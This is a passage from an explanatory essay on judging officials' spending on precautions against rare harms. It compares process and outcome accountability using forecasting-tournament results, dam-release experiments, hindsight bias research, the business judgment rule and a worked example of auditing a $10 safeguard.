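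People who know the views of the audience they answer to tend to adopt them, as Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) predicted in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. An agency may therefore write a careful-looking case for doing little if it answers to legislators who hate waste, or for spending if it answers to a nervous committee. If nobody expects a hearing until after a quiet year, the hearing comes too late to improve the decision.

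In a 2014 chapter, Patil and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the early experiments. People in the process groups usually did not know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had to prepare for any objection, whereas officials often know from their agency's manual. Interviewing people also shows them more respect than offering them a bonus, which may account for some of the benefit.

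Later experiments found narrower benefits or none. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reported three studies in which people made predictions from several clues. Process accountability improved predictions when each clue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen, 2017) found no benefit.

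Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, also had people learn to predict results from unreliable clues. Process accountability made people follow the rules too closely, and outcome accountability made them stray too far from them. In two further studies, group norms reduced these errors.

### Ten months of forecasting

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer test. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The volunteers received 90 minutes of training, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy, on process, or on both equally.

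For half of the process score, other trained forecasters rated the volunteers' written reasons without seeing their names or probabilities. The other half was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that happens scores

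(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

| What the forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's combined forecasts | How often their written reasons led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| **Both** | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| **Process** | 0.330 | 10.6% |

On a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who always gave the right answer a 63% chance would score about 0.277, and one who always gave it 59% would score about 0.330. The gap grew during the season, although it was smaller for individual forecasters than for the groups. Forecasters who were accountable for their process wrote more persuasive reasons, but readers who changed their minds improved about equally whichever group had persuaded them.

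Forecasters who answered to nobody scored 0.411. That comparison is less reliable, because the researchers recruited them separately and did not train them.

The tournament weakens the case for process accountability, but its conditions suited learning from results. Forecasters held accountable for accuracy received about three scores a month, whereas an agency that protects a town against a rare flood may wait decades for its first result.

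### When a poor decision turns out well

In October 1986, after heavy rain, the US Army Corps of Engineers had to decide whether to release water from Keystone Dam in Oklahoma. An early release would certainly cause minor flooding. The engineers held the water back, but more rain came, and they had to release so much that it caused major flooding and infuriated people downstream.

Mowen's *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome* tested this dilemma in two experiments. In the second, 109 adults imagined living below a dam. Releasing water early would flood 300 homes. Holding it would flood none if the rain stopped and 600 if it continued. The dam's manager always held the water, which was the better choice when the chance of more rain was one in three, because it would flood 200 homes on average, and the worse choice when the chance was two in three, because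 it would flood 400.

The outcome explained about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings of the decision, and the odds explained far less. People rated the good and bad decisions about equally when the rain stopped, and rated the bad one lower only when a flood followed.

In the first experiment, with 85 business students, the manager who held the water despite a four in five chance of rain and avoided a bad outcome received the highest rating. Mowen calls this the "hero effect", though the pattern was weak enough to be due to chance.

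The participants had understood the odds, because when Mowen asked what they would have done themselves, they were more willing to release the water if rain was likely. They seem to have ignored the odds when they judged someone else's success. An oversight body that examines the reasoning only after a disaster will therefore miss many bad decisions. However, no manager in either experiment released the water, so we can't tell how people would judge one who flooded 300 homes to prepare for rain that never came.

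### A record from before the outcome

A dated record of the estimates behind a decision can protect the decision maker from a reviewer's hindsight bias. It should give the chance of harm, the size of the possible loss, the cost and effect of the safeguard, and the source of each figure. Nobody gave President Ford a probability of a pandemic in 1976, so later reviewers had no estimate to check.

The record should also keep the probability separate from the decision about how cautious to be. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence, in which an analyst justifies overestimating an enemy because underestimating it would have been much worse. If an agency believes the chance of a terrible attack is 2% but writes 10% to get funding, reviewers will later find a bad forecast. If it writes 2% and explains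 why that is enough to justify the spending, reviewers can check the estimate and legislators can argue about the threshold.

Tetlock and Mellers want managers to tell analysts in advance how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. Otherwise, two equally skilled analysts may give opposite warnings because they guessed differently about what their managers would accept.

A record does not reduce outcome bias. The people who want the money also usually write the record, so they can choose the most alarming figures.

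### Conditions for stopping

Officials can write down in advance what evidence would make them end a precaution, much as Neustadt and Fineberg advised after the swine flu programme. Evidence that the precaution does not hide, such as a laboratory test, losses at unprotected sites, or the arrival of a cheaper safeguard, is a better condition than a set number of quiet years, because even ten quiet years barely change the estimate of the danger when an effective precaution is in place.

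PG&E could have promised to stop its enhanced tree clearing once the risk reduction per dollar fell below a set level. California's commission would then have had less need to decide whether the company should have stopped in February or October.

Someone still has to decide whether the condition has been met, and that person has often spent years defending the precaution. Simonson and Staw found in 1992 that people are less likely to keep funding a failing choice when they are judged on how they made the decision, so an outside reviewer who asks for reasons may help. Written conditions can also omit problems that nobody expected. A plan written in March 1976 about the spread of the virus would probably not have mentioned a rare form of paralysis.

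### Reviewers who do not know the result

Kamin and Rachlinski, whose own instructions to mock jurors failed to reduce hindsight bias, list other failed attempts. Researchers had urged people to try harder, paid them for unbiased answers and warned them about the bias. Hiding the outcome may be the only way to eliminate the bias completely. Wexler and Schopp proposed splitting trials so that a jury would decide whether someone had been negligent before hearing what happened. But jurors would guess that an accident had brought the case to court, and in 1995 Kamin and Rachlinski knew of no trial split for this purpose.

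Blind review, in which reviewers don't know the outcome, is easier for spending on precautions, because an auditor can examine a flood-protection file before the flood season begins. An oversight body could also give reviewers old files with the outcomes removed, including some cases where harm followed and some where it didn't. It could not do this with famous cases such as the Year 2000 computer repairs, because reviewers would already know how they turned out.

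Hiding the result also discards evidence about what the decision maker privately knew, the kind of evidence Sanchirico defends. But a quiet year after an effective precaution contains almost no such evidence.

### Similar places without the precaution

Reviewers can estimate what would have happened by looking at places that faced the same danger and did nothing. They need many of them. If 20 unprotected towns each have a 5% chance of flooding in a year, independently of one another, the chance that none floods is

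0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

With 60 towns it falls to about 5%. But one storm can flood many towns at once, so even 60 may provide little more evidence than a few.

The unprotected places may also differ from the protected ones or benefit from their precautions, as Italy benefited from other countries' Year 2000 repairs. Even a perfect comparison would count against the decision maker only if it had been available when the decision was made.

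### Many decisions together

Luck matters less when reviewers score a large number of forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers explain that this protects unlucky analysts, and protects policymakers from analysts who have merely been lucky. But reviewers need a very long record to judge forecasts of rare harms. Suppose the true chance of harm is 5% a year, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 1%. After a quiet year, their Brier scores are 0.005 and 0.0002, and because lower scores are better, the worse forecaster looks better. In a year with harm, the worse forecaster's score is about 0.155 higher than the other's, enough to outweigh 32 quiet years. But there is a 36% chance that no harm occurs in 20 years.

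The preparedness paradox also distorts how warnings are scored when officials act on them. Tetlock and Mellers call such warnings self-negating prophecies and give the Year 2000 problem as a disputed example. Reviewers can avoid this by scoring predictions about things the safeguard does not change, such as its price or the number of faults inspectors will find. For instance, anyone could check PG&E's forecast of how many trees it would cut down.

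People can manipulate scores too. When the food company Heinz paid bonuses to division managers only if earnings rose each year, the managers changed the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. An agency could improve its accuracy score by adding easy predictions or by calling its errors "just off on timing".

### A rule against second-guessing

In company law, the business judgment rule guards against judging directors' decisions in hindsight. American courts presume that directors made a business decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. Shareholders who sue over a loss have to overcome that presumption, and the loss alone is not enough. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that, in law, a bad business decision is one that violates due care, not necessarily one that loses money.

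The business judgment rule therefore puts the burden of proof on the critics, whereas the prudence test for utilities puts it on the company.

The rule does not protect directors who had a personal interest in the decision, acted in bad faith or failed to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's highest court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. The buyer was paying well above the market price, but the court did not accept this as an excuse for the directors' lack of preparation.

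The rule binds only judges, so shareholders can still sell their shares or vote against the directors. If a legislature adopted a similar rule for safety spending, officials might avoid a lawsuit but could still lose an election. The rule would also protect a board that carefully studied a safeguard and then paid far too much for it.

### What process review can miss

People write for reviewers when they know reviewers will read their files. In a 2014 chapter, Patil and colleagues call the result "cosmetic compliance". Tetlock and Mellers worry that analysts will put their effort into convincing superiors that their work is rigorous instead of into understanding the world.

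Standard practice also gives people an excuse however a decision turns out, so they have little reason to abandon a practice that no longer works. Different professions may each defend their own standard practice. According to *Do the Right Thing*, which simulated a meeting at an advertising agency, managers who have to justify themselves may favour their own department's methods, making it harder for a mixed group to agree.

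Reasoning can be thoroughly documented and still be poor. The table of four cases that one adviser used in 1976 would have looked systematic to an auditor, but it left out any harm from needless vaccination. Reviewers who ignore results altogether also can't learn from them. Chang and colleagues think this may be why the forecasters held accountable for accuracy did better, since people can learn things from events that no guideline yet includes.

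People's choice of standard also depends on whom they trust. Patil and colleagues describe a 2013 study of American managers, in which liberals tended to want strict outcome accountability for companies' hiring and promotion of minorities, and conservatives wanted it for public school teachers. When the managers learned that people had cheated to meet their targets, those who trusted the group blamed the targets, and those who did not blamed the cheaters. An agency that the public already distrusts will therefore find it hard to persuade people to judge its reasoning instead of its results.

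### Combining the two

Some banks limit the risks their staff may take and reward profits made within those limits. Someone who makes a lot of money by breaking the limits can lose their job. In the forecasting tournament, people held accountable for both process and accuracy were almost as accurate as those held accountable only for accuracy, and almost as persuasive as those held accountable only for process.

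Systems for judging officials on both reasoning and results can fail when people concentrate on one and neglect the other, or delay a decision by analysing it further to satisfy both. For rare harms, it is sensible to judge officials by their reasoning and use the results to revise the estimate of the danger. Officials would then have no reason to fear a year in which the harm did not occur, and the next budget could still reflect the revised estimate. None of these experiments tested that arrangement on precautions.

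### The file for a $10 safeguard

If an auditor is judging the purchase of a $10 safeguard that removed a 5% chance of losing $400, the file should be dated before the purchase. It should include the source of the 5% estimate, the alternatives, and a promise to reconsider if the estimate falls below the break-even chance of 2.5%.

Suppose the 5% estimate came from three losses in 60 years of records from similar, unprotected sites. Even if the true chance were only 2.5%, there would be about a 19% chance of seeing three or more losses, so the auditor could fairly call the evidence thin. But the buyer had no better estimate, and at 5% the safeguard was worth $20.

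| What the file contains | Verdict |
|---|---|
| **The 5% estimate with its source, and no better option** | Justified |
| **The same estimate, plus an offer to remove four fifths of the risk for $4** | Partly wasteful, because the last $6 bought protection worth only $4 |
| **The buyer's own data, which put the chance at 1%** | Wasteful, because the protection was worth only $4 |
| **A sound 5% estimate, then new evidence of 1% before the buyer renewed** | First purchase justified, renewal wasteful |
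| **A sound 5% estimate, then proof after the purchase that the danger was never real** | Justified, but the buyer should not renew |
| **A figure of 5% with no source** | Undecided, so the result depends on who has to prove the case |
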